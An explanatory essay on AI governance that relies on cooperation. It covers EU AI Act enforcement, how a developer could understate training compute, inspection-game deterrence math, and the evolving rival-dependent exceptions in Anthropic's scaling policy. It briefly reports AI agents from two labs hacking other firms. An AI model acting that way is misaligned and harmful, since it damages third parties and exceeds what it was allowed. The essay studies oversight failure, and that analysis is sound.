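# AI governance that depends on cooperation, and how it fails when actors defect

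## What a rule needs from the people it governs

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it works only if the people it governs cooperate. A law may require a developer to describe its own safety tests, a treaty may depend on each state declaring its own data centers, and a company's published safety policy lasts only as long as its managers choose to follow it. These arrangements can do a lot of good when people report honestly, stay within the overseer's reach and accept correction. They do less, and sometimes nothing, when people defect by breaking or leaving the arrangement, openly or in secret, for their own gain.

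Arms inspectors and bank regulators have faced this problem for decades, but AI adds another difficulty. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and after that even an honest developer may not know who is running the model or for what purpose.

### Five steps

Every governance mechanism, from a pledge to a treaty, has to settle whom it covers, what information reaches the overseer, who judges that information, what consequence follows, and whether the actor can leave. The governed can withhold something at each step. The European Union's 2024 AI Act provides current examples. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, began in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since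 August 2, 2026.

The EU AI Act relies first on developers to recognize that its duties apply to them, by checking their models against the criteria in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, but only if it knows that the model exists. Even a well-known company can dispute that a rule applies to it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office is investigating the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays the report. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

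Regulators get most of their information from the developers they govern, because the developers hold the logs. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats the power to demand documents as the foundation of everything else the AI Office can do. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and that supervision before then was "very cooperative." The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists a secure tool for whistleblowers and a reporting line for firms that build on someone else's model, but both still need a person inside the developer, or close to it, who is willing to talk.

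Cryptography helps less here than its advocates sometimes suggest. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a digital certificate that hospitals or insurers would check before an AI system could operate. The applicant's evidence would carry a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Saparning argues that this removes the need to trust the vendor, but the hash only shows whether the file was edited after submission. It doesn't show whether a test report was true when submitted, and there is no file to check if someone never applies.

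Regulators who rely on judgment need staff who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, and they need access to the model itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 and notes that independent evaluators are even scarcer. An overseer with so few staff relies on the companies' own tests, so even its judgment depends partly on their good faith.

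A penalty works only if the actor has something to lose, such as money, a license or a market it wants to keep. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps fines and orders to withdraw a model in reserve. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same for breaking the main duties, ignoring a request for information and refusing access to a model. A company that withholds files to hide a breach therefore risks as large a fine as it would for the breach itself, but only if the AI Office notices that something is missing.

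The arrangement binds developers only as long as they want European customers, because they can legally leave it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU may clearly rule out its use on the EU market. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, the duties fall on that firm.

Verification means establishing, without relying only on a party's word, whether that party kept a rule. Enforcement means making a violation impossible or attaching a consequence to it. A regulator can have far more capacity for one than for the other.

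### Who is on the other side

A cooperative actor follows a rule and reports truthfully without being forced. A self-interested actor follows it as long as complying is less of a burden than the likely consequences of breaking it, and interprets unclear clauses in whatever way demands the least. An adversarial actor works to defeat the rule or its checks. These labels describe conduct toward a particular rule, so one company can fit all three in a year. For example, it may report security incidents promptly, argue over what counts as a training run, and hide a shipment of chips.

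In other cases, there is no one to label. Under uncontrolled conditions, nobody the rule can reach controls the system, as when copies of a model run on private machines. The people running those copies may be harmless, but the overseer has no way to find out.

For safeguards built into chips, researchers use a finer scale. It comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on hardware that could prove what a chip is doing or stop it from working without a valid license. The scale has three settings, whose definitions O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, repeat:

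- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend a good deal but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and do not mind who finds out.

The report's "adversary" is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation.

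The scale tracks both budget and fear of discovery because the two call for different defenses. A tamper-evident seal, for example, does not stop anyone from opening a chip's housing, but it lets an inspector see quickly that someone has. It may be enough against a rich company with a reputation to protect, provided that an inspector comes. It offers no protection against a government that has stopped caring about inspectors. In that case, the hardware has to be tamper-proof, which O'Gara and colleagues define as making tampering impossible within the means of any relevant attacker. That standard is hard to meet, partly because chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here it has to work against a user who has physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. A year later, O'Gara and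 colleagues noted that existing anti-tamper techniques had seen little testing on high-performance AI chips.

The distinction between covert and open adversaries is also useful outside hardware. A firm that keeps two sets of books is a covert adversary and worries about surprise inspections, while a state that expels the inspectors is an open one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly rates no control on running models as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself.

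### Four places where cooperation runs out

*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies this thinking to the identity of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. If an agent commits fraud, investigators need to know whose it was. Current proposals include identifiers that the model's provider issues, signed "cards" that describe an agent, and decentralized registries. According to the paper, all of them assume that whoever issues or vouches for the identity is willing to cooperate, and that assumption is itself a vulnerability. It names four cases where cooperation fails:

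- open-source models with no provider behind them;
- laboratories that cooperate in part and are more transparent at some times than at others;
- adversarial providers that gain from hiding which agents are theirs;
- jurisdictions beyond the regulator's reach.

The list also applies outside agent identity, because each case makes a different step fail. If there is no provider, the rule has nobody to cover. A partly cooperative laboratory sends incomplete information, and an adversarial one sends false information. If the actor is in a jurisdiction the overseer cannot reach, the overseer may know exactly what happened but be unable to impose any consequence.

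The paper also claims that regimes built on identity (attribution, liability, audit, deterrence) fail when people need them most. This is right if the worst harm comes from people who hide, but it is less clearly right about harm so far. The hacks that led to the AI Office's investigation came from the agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with known addresses that had both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. A regime that can reach only firms like these would still be useful. The paper's remedy, treating resistance to adversaries as a basic design requirement, makes most sense where the four cases are common or where a single failure would do great harm.

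### One reporting duty, four actors

The Act's duty to report large training runs illustrates all five steps. The law measures compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk," and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it.

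Suppose an honest company plans a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data. The Commission's guidelines offer an approximation for some large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

That gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The company can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it achieves. About 3,900 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak, come to the same total. The company makes this estimate before training starts and sends the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, with its method. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make the model harmless. It then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect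 the weights from theft. It could avoid all this by staying out of Europe, but it decides that European customers are worth the trouble. The duty has worked at every step, although the AI Office has so far verified nothing the company told it.

If the same company writes down 31 percent of peak when its logs show 40, the total drops to 9.3 × 10²⁴ and no notice goes out. The guidelines accept any method whose result is, in the provider's "best judgement," accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate, and the true figure here is 29 percent above it. The margin exists because honest estimates are uncertain. A deliberately low figure is not a best judgement, but an outsider who sees only the estimate would struggle to tell it from an honest one. The company also decides which work was exploratory research, which the guidelines leave out of the count when it improved the model only through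 lessons that humans learned. If an employee reports the understatement or a formal request brings up the logs, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the company.

Underreporting matters more when a company is close to the threshold. O'Gara and colleagues describe frontier developers as typically using more than 100,000 H100s. Over the same 90 days at the same efficiency, 100,000 of these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, some thirty times the threshold. A company that underreported that figure by a quarter would still be subject to the duty. A crude threshold is therefore fairly robust against modest lying by the largest companies, which it is mainly meant to catch.

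The Act's duty does not cover a hostile state that trains a model for its own intelligence service. The Act counts public authorities as providers only if they place a model on the EU market, which such a state never does. The later steps therefore cannot apply either, since there is no turnover to fine and no European product to withdraw. Someone else might still report the training. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, as CNAS describes. Such reports would reveal a state that rented American machines, but not one that had bought or smuggled its own chips.

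Last, if the honest company published its weights, an unknown person could download the model and retrain it slightly for their own purposes. The company had the duty to report, and met it. The person would become a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, which here means more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about 40 years on eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most modifications will stay below this threshold, and defends that choice as support for innovation. So this person has broken no reporting rule and told no lies. Their use of the model may be dangerous or may be a hobby, and a duty to report training runs doesn't let the overseer tell which.

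### Weakening and collapse

Some mechanisms weaken gradually. One company slightly misstates a figure, another keeps its best model out of Europe, and the number of models grows faster than the staff who examine them. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar problem in hardware, where every month without built-in safeguards adds to the stock of chips that lack them and are harder to govern. When a mechanism weakens gradually, the rest of it keeps working and there is usually time for repairs. For example, the Commission can adjust its compute threshold and hire more staff.

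Governance can collapse suddenly when it depends entirely on one secret, one decision or one copy. A single revocation ended the American reporting order. Control over who may run a model can end on the day its weights become public, because nobody can recall the downloads. In one hardware design that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, chips run only with a digital license, which the issuer signs with a private key and each chip checks against a matching public key. A thief who copied the issuer's key could write valid licenses for any chip in the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an attacker who extracted a private key from a chip could use it to send false reports, which would carry valid signatures and look normal to the overseer.

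## When keeping a rule pays better than breaking it

The standard account of when a self-interested company keeps a rule comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. For a company that cares only about its average return, a penalty deters when

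p × F > g

where g is the gain from the violation, F is the penalty and p is the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that hiding a large training run is worth €100 million to a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be €300 million, so the developer complies if it puts the chance of paying at more than one in three.

Under the inequality, a government can make up for less detection with larger fines. Detection requires police and courts, while fines cost little to collect. Becker showed that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous amounts. A cap on fines rules this out, as does a company's ability to go bankrupt. Becker also cited early crime statistics in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment.

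### When inspections cost money

Becker treated the chance of conviction as something the authorities set. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that police respond to offenders just as offenders respond to police. Deciding whether to speed is therefore unlike deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the weather doesn't respond to what people do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces game theorists' work on this kind of problem back to the arms control studies of the 1960s.

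In the simplest inspection game, an inspector visits a company with probability q, at a cost of c per visit. If the company is breaking the rule, the visit detects it with probability d. An undetected violation earns the company g. If the inspector detects it, the company forfeits that gain and pays F, and the public avoids a harm of L. The company's expected return from a violation is then

(1 − qd) × g − qd × F

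Complying earns zero, so the company stops gaining from violations when the inspection rate reaches

q = g / (d(g + F))

The inspector makes a similar calculation. If the company violates with probability v, an average visit prevents vdL of harm, which covers the cost of the visit when

v = c / (dL)

If both rates are below 100 percent, they are the game's only equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The table uses g = 100 and F = 300, as in the example above, and adds a visit cost of 5 and a harm of 500.

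| Chance that a visit detects a violation (d) | Inspection rate needed | How often the company violates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 125% (impossible) | 100% |

In the last row, the company breaks the rule every time even though the inspector comes every time. Deterrence fails when d falls below g/(g + F), which is 25 percent here. As d drops past that threshold, the company goes from violating about 4 percent of the time to violating every time. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state deciding whether to break an arms control treaty. A fine of at least 400 would restore deterrence at d = 0.2, but the AI Act doesn't allow one that high for a company of this size.

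The formula also applies only if the inspector can take the gain away. If the company keeps it, the required inspection rate is g/(dF), which is 33 percent with perfect detection and 67 percent at d = 0.5. This case is often more realistic for AI, because engineers still know what they learned from a forbidden training run after a regulator orders the product off the market.

The formula for the violation rate v does not include the fine F. If the fine rises from 300 to 900, the company at first violates less. Visits are then no longer worth their cost, so the inspector, assuming perfect detection, cuts them from 25 percent to 10 percent. Violations return to 1 percent, where a visit is again just worth its cost. A heavier fine therefore reduces inspections without changing the final violation rate. Tsebelis proved this and also that rewards for good behavior have the same effect.

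The result depends on the inspector's motives. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the inspector keeps the fines, so a heavier fine makes each catch more valuable and the share of fare dodgers falls. The result also depends on the inspector being free to cut back on inspections. In an arms control version of the game, Avenhaus shows that an inspector can obtain full compliance by announcing a policy that others trust it to follow. In the example above, an agency with perfect detection could make violations unprofitable by committing to inspect 26 percent of the time. It would then have to keep paying inspectors who find no violations, and that budget would be easy to cut.

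A heavier penalty reduced theft in a laboratory experiment, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play thieves and inspectors for money. A theft brought 5 points, and the penalty was either 6 or 25. In theory, the heavier penalty should have left theft at 50 percent and cut inspections from 83 percent to 20. Instead, it reduced both, and theft fell more than inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that fines work because people don't reason as far as the theory requires, though they note that field studies disagree about whether heavier punishment deters. Each penalty also lasted only 15 rounds, and Tsebelis had allowed for a short-run drop in crime before inspectors adjust.

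Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Violations were suppressed both by high penalties and by penalties barely above the gain from breaking the rule, while penalties in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. Inspectors who copy one another resemble a police force more than a single agency watching a few large companies, so this last result is less worrying than it sounds for the AI Office, which has 36 model evaluators.

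### Threats about the future

No court can enforce a fine against a powerful state that ignores its rulings. The main penalty for breaking an agreement with a rival is often that the rival stops cooperating too, which matters only if the two expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each side earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a side that defects when the other cooperates earns 5. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round. It is lower for actors who are impatient or doubt there will be a next round.

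If the victim responds to cheating by defecting forever, the cheater gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation therefore holds if δ is at least 0.5.

Slow detection raises this threshold. If the cheat can collect 5 points for four rounds before the other side notices, cooperation needs δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, or a δ of about 0.84. In other words, a point four rounds away must still be worth at least half a point today. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves a general condition for cheating that comes to light with some probability ψ in each round. With these payoffs it reduces to

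δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ψ)

which gives 0.83 for a 20 percent chance of detection. Dasdan's condition excludes false alarms. If a mistaken accusation ended cooperation in 5 percent of rounds, even two honest parties would stay together for only 20 rounds on average.

Punishment in later rounds also requires that there be later rounds. Suppose a single round of cheating has a probability s of winning outright, after which the cheat earns 5 forever and nobody can respond. The required discount factor becomes

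δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − s))

At s = 0.25 this is 0.67, and at s = 0.5 it reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. This is the main reason to doubt that lessons from trade or fishing agreements carry over to advanced AI, where some governments and companies believe that the first to build a much more capable system could keep its lead for good. If they are right, the other parties have to catch a cheater before it succeeds.

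### Several parties, and the choice to join

Some rules fail as soon as one party breaks them. If ten developers each comply with 95 percent probability, independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one defects. To reduce that to 5 percent, each developer would have to comply with about 99.5 percent probability. This matters for a rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because one release defeats the rule, but much less for a rule on reporting energy use, because nine honest reports out of ten are still useful.

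But developers' decisions affect one another. One defection can persuade others that restraint is pointless, or a shared fear of scandal can keep everyone following the rule. A crowded industry may also put more pressure on each developer to move quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.

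A heavier penalty can also keep parties out of an agreement. Suppose that honest membership is worth 12 to a developer after compliance costs, and that cheating gains 100 if undetected. Violators have a 25 percent chance of being caught, and honest members have a 5 percent chance of a wrongful fine. The developer joins only if the fine is below 240, since 5 percent of 240 is 12. But the fine has to be at least 375 to deter cheating, because wrongful fines also make honesty less attractive. No fine meets both conditions. If better evidence cuts the chance of a wrongful fine to 2 percent, any fine between about 330 and 600 meets both. The AI Act's penalties are limited in the same way, because a developer can avoid them by staying out of Europe.

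### What models of AI competition assume

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines the problem of decisive breakout with the choice to join an agreement. Two countries pause AI development, and each can pay for monitoring that may reveal a secret advance by the other. The honest country restarts its own program if it discovers the advance in time, but no punishment follows if it discovers the advance too late.

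In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. By the inspection game's formula, g/(g + F), cheating has no advantage on average once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

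At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so the monitors have a year to detect the attempt. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after 24 months the catch-up time is down to 5.7 months. Monitoring has to become more intensive to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent, and in the example it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

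The dates depend on uncertain inputs. Gan states that no evidence guides two of the values behind the payoffs, and takes the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same simulation the country that was ahead still reaches the final level of capability first. Even if the dates are wrong, it seems likely that a fixed inspection schedule can become too slow while everyone is complying.

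In some models, firms hold back even without an inspector. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the pacing strategy they study is not. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm that races endangers its own profits. In between, either can happen, so each firm's expectations about the other matter. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable models for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In a related model where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find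 that firms also take development further into danger when they learn about their rivals more slowly.

Whether an actor does better by keeping a rule or breaking it can depend on how much the winner gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that players deploy too early even when they take the harm of global ruin into account. In that model, verification slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable and argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. It assigns a safety level of 1 to a country that pauses and assumes a level of 0.85 for one that races.

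Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, is more optimistic about institutions and gives conditions under which every developer cooperates and shares information. The model assumes that an audit catches a defector 80 percent of the time and that punishment is credible, both of which would be hard to achieve in a real agreement. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which everyone observes every move perfectly, which conflicts with the assumption that audits miss 20 percent of defectors.

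Experiments suggest that defection is most likely to start with whoever is behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each unsafe move adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. From the fifth round on, the race has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, which works much like a discount factor. Language models playing the game chose more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human subjects. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their rival's previous move and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. If companies behave similarly, an average compliance rate of 95 percent could hide a trailing company that complies far less often. In the first game, though,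 unsafe moves harm only the company that makes them, so the game leaves out harm to others, which is the main reason for regulation.

### When nobody knows the gain

All these thresholds assume that someone knows the payoffs. Rauhut and Junker doubt that people know their opponents' payoffs even in a simple game of theft, and Dasdan notes that nobody has measured the discount factor or the chance of detection for AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know how dangerous the technology is, but experts disagree widely about it.

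Small errors in estimating the gain from cheating can make deterrence fail. In the inspection game with d = 0.5, a regulator who believes that cheating is worth 100 will inspect half the time. If it is really worth 200, the regulator has to inspect 80 percent of the time to deter it, and if it is worth 400, even constant inspection will not. Inspecting 60 percent of the time as a precaution would deter cheating only if it is worth no more than about 129. The penalty is uncertain too. A company that expects a friendly technical dialogue followed by a fine of 100, rather than the maximum of 300, will comply only if the regulator inspects every time.

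For an ordinary reporting duty, a regulator can handle this by leaving a generous margin, because the most a company could save by cheating is limited. That doesn't work for a prize with no clear upper limit, such as lasting control of the most capable AI. As the gain from cheating, g, grows relative to the penalty, F, the required chance of detection, g/(g + F), approaches certainty, and the only reliable enforcement left is to make the violation impossible.

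## Voluntary company commitments and their exceptions for rivals

Most leading AI developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to protect the public from any they find. Unless a law makes such a promise binding, the main penalty for breaking it is a damaged reputation and any resulting loss of staff and customers.

Companies usually make these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what the frameworks have in common.

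### From threshold to decision

The clearest example is version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education make biological or chemical weapons. It required full testing of a new model that was much more capable than the last one tested, which meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more processing power) or six months of accumulated improvements.

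Testers then worked out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe and tried to get a version without safety training to demonstrate the skills required. If Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

A model that crossed the threshold needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). The safeguards had to make it very hard to get help with weapons from the model, and had to protect its weights from criminals and most other thieves, though not from a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. If neither these safeguards nor a temporary equivalent was possible, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

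The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the decisions at each stage and settled what ambiguous clauses meant. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. An outside reviewer checked about once a year whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether it had reached the right conclusions.

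The company sets the threshold, runs the test, designs the safeguard and decides whether to go ahead. In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its own compliance during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. There was a reasonable argument for the longer interval, since rushed tests tend to be worse, but Anthropic was relaxing a rule it had itself broken.

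Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

### What outsiders could see of the White House commitments

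In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on safety. Apple joined in July 2024. The largest check on whether companies keep voluntary promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

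The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence from the company itself, which does not prove that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have little to guard. Apple signed less than six months before the cutoff. The original wording also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which may have left some companies with nothing to do.

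The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own documents, excluding press reports and outside analysis, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice well. The scores don't measure whether the commitments changed anything, because a company may already have been doing the same things. Still, well over a year after most of the companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilling them, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

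### How Anthropic's exception grew

Unlike the White House commitments, companies' safety frameworks increasingly depend on what other companies do. This change is clearest in the successive versions of Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) began as a nearly unconditional promise. Version 1.0 committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outstripped its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure the danger of its own model as though other companies' language models did not exist, to avoid a "race to the bottom." The one exception was for an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

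In October 2024, Anthropic released version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which it still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But as Williams and Freund point out, the second version widened the exception. By version 2.2, the clause applied if any other leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The earlier references to a rogue state and to consulting governments were gone, and the clause was in a footnote that many readers seem to have missed.

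On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the implied promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping at least the ASL-3 protections already in place. It recommends stronger measures for the industry, such as security that can stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights, but no longer promises to adopt them alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

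In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports describe how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them. Later revisions have mostly adjusted these arrangements. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, guaranteed access to the unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

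Every version of the policy has let Anthropic change it with its board's approval. Version 3.4 lets the company publish a change on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance warning.

### What Anthropic would have to know about its rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", uses three scenarios to set out when Anthropic would still hold back. The scenarios are unchanged from version 3.0.

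| Scenario | What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, with delays if necessary |
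| General upleveling | A competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first scenario requires "clear evidence" about models that rivals have not released and may not have finished training. Anthropic can follow their products and publications, but neither would rule out a secret project. Secrecy only weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but here it would keep the commitment from ever taking effect. The scenario is also easier to leave than to enter, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, but can stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant.

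In the second scenario, Anthropic needs a complete list of the competitors that are close to building such a model, including any abroad, and strong evidence about the safety of each. That evidence would have to cover security measures and internal monitoring, which companies often keep confidential, as the low scores for weight security suggest. One secretive competitor is enough to stop the commitment from applying. A competitor that publishes convincing evidence helps hold Anthropic to the commitment, so rivals that want Anthropic to be careful have a reason to be open.

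The third scenario is the easiest to recognize because it involves only one competitor and one safeguard. Anthropic can test from outside whether a rival's chatbot refuses dangerous requests more reliably. It would have more trouble learning what the safeguard cost the rival, or comparing measures that users never see. The promise for this scenario is also the weakest of the three, since it doesn't require any delay.

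None of the scenarios in the table covers a careless competitor close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation and the one where a company would feel the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic left it out deliberately because it believes that pausing alone could then make the world less safe. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table leaves out. If it goes ahead partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards, and both the board and the Trust must approve.

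The first two promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable," which Anthropic has revised without changing the scenarios. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In version 3.4, the definition is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The second test would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down. Anthropic says it is trying to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. That seems fair, but it means that a company's own forecast of AI progress now helps determine whether its promises apply.

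### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, argued that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited the American think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped to wait for such security, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

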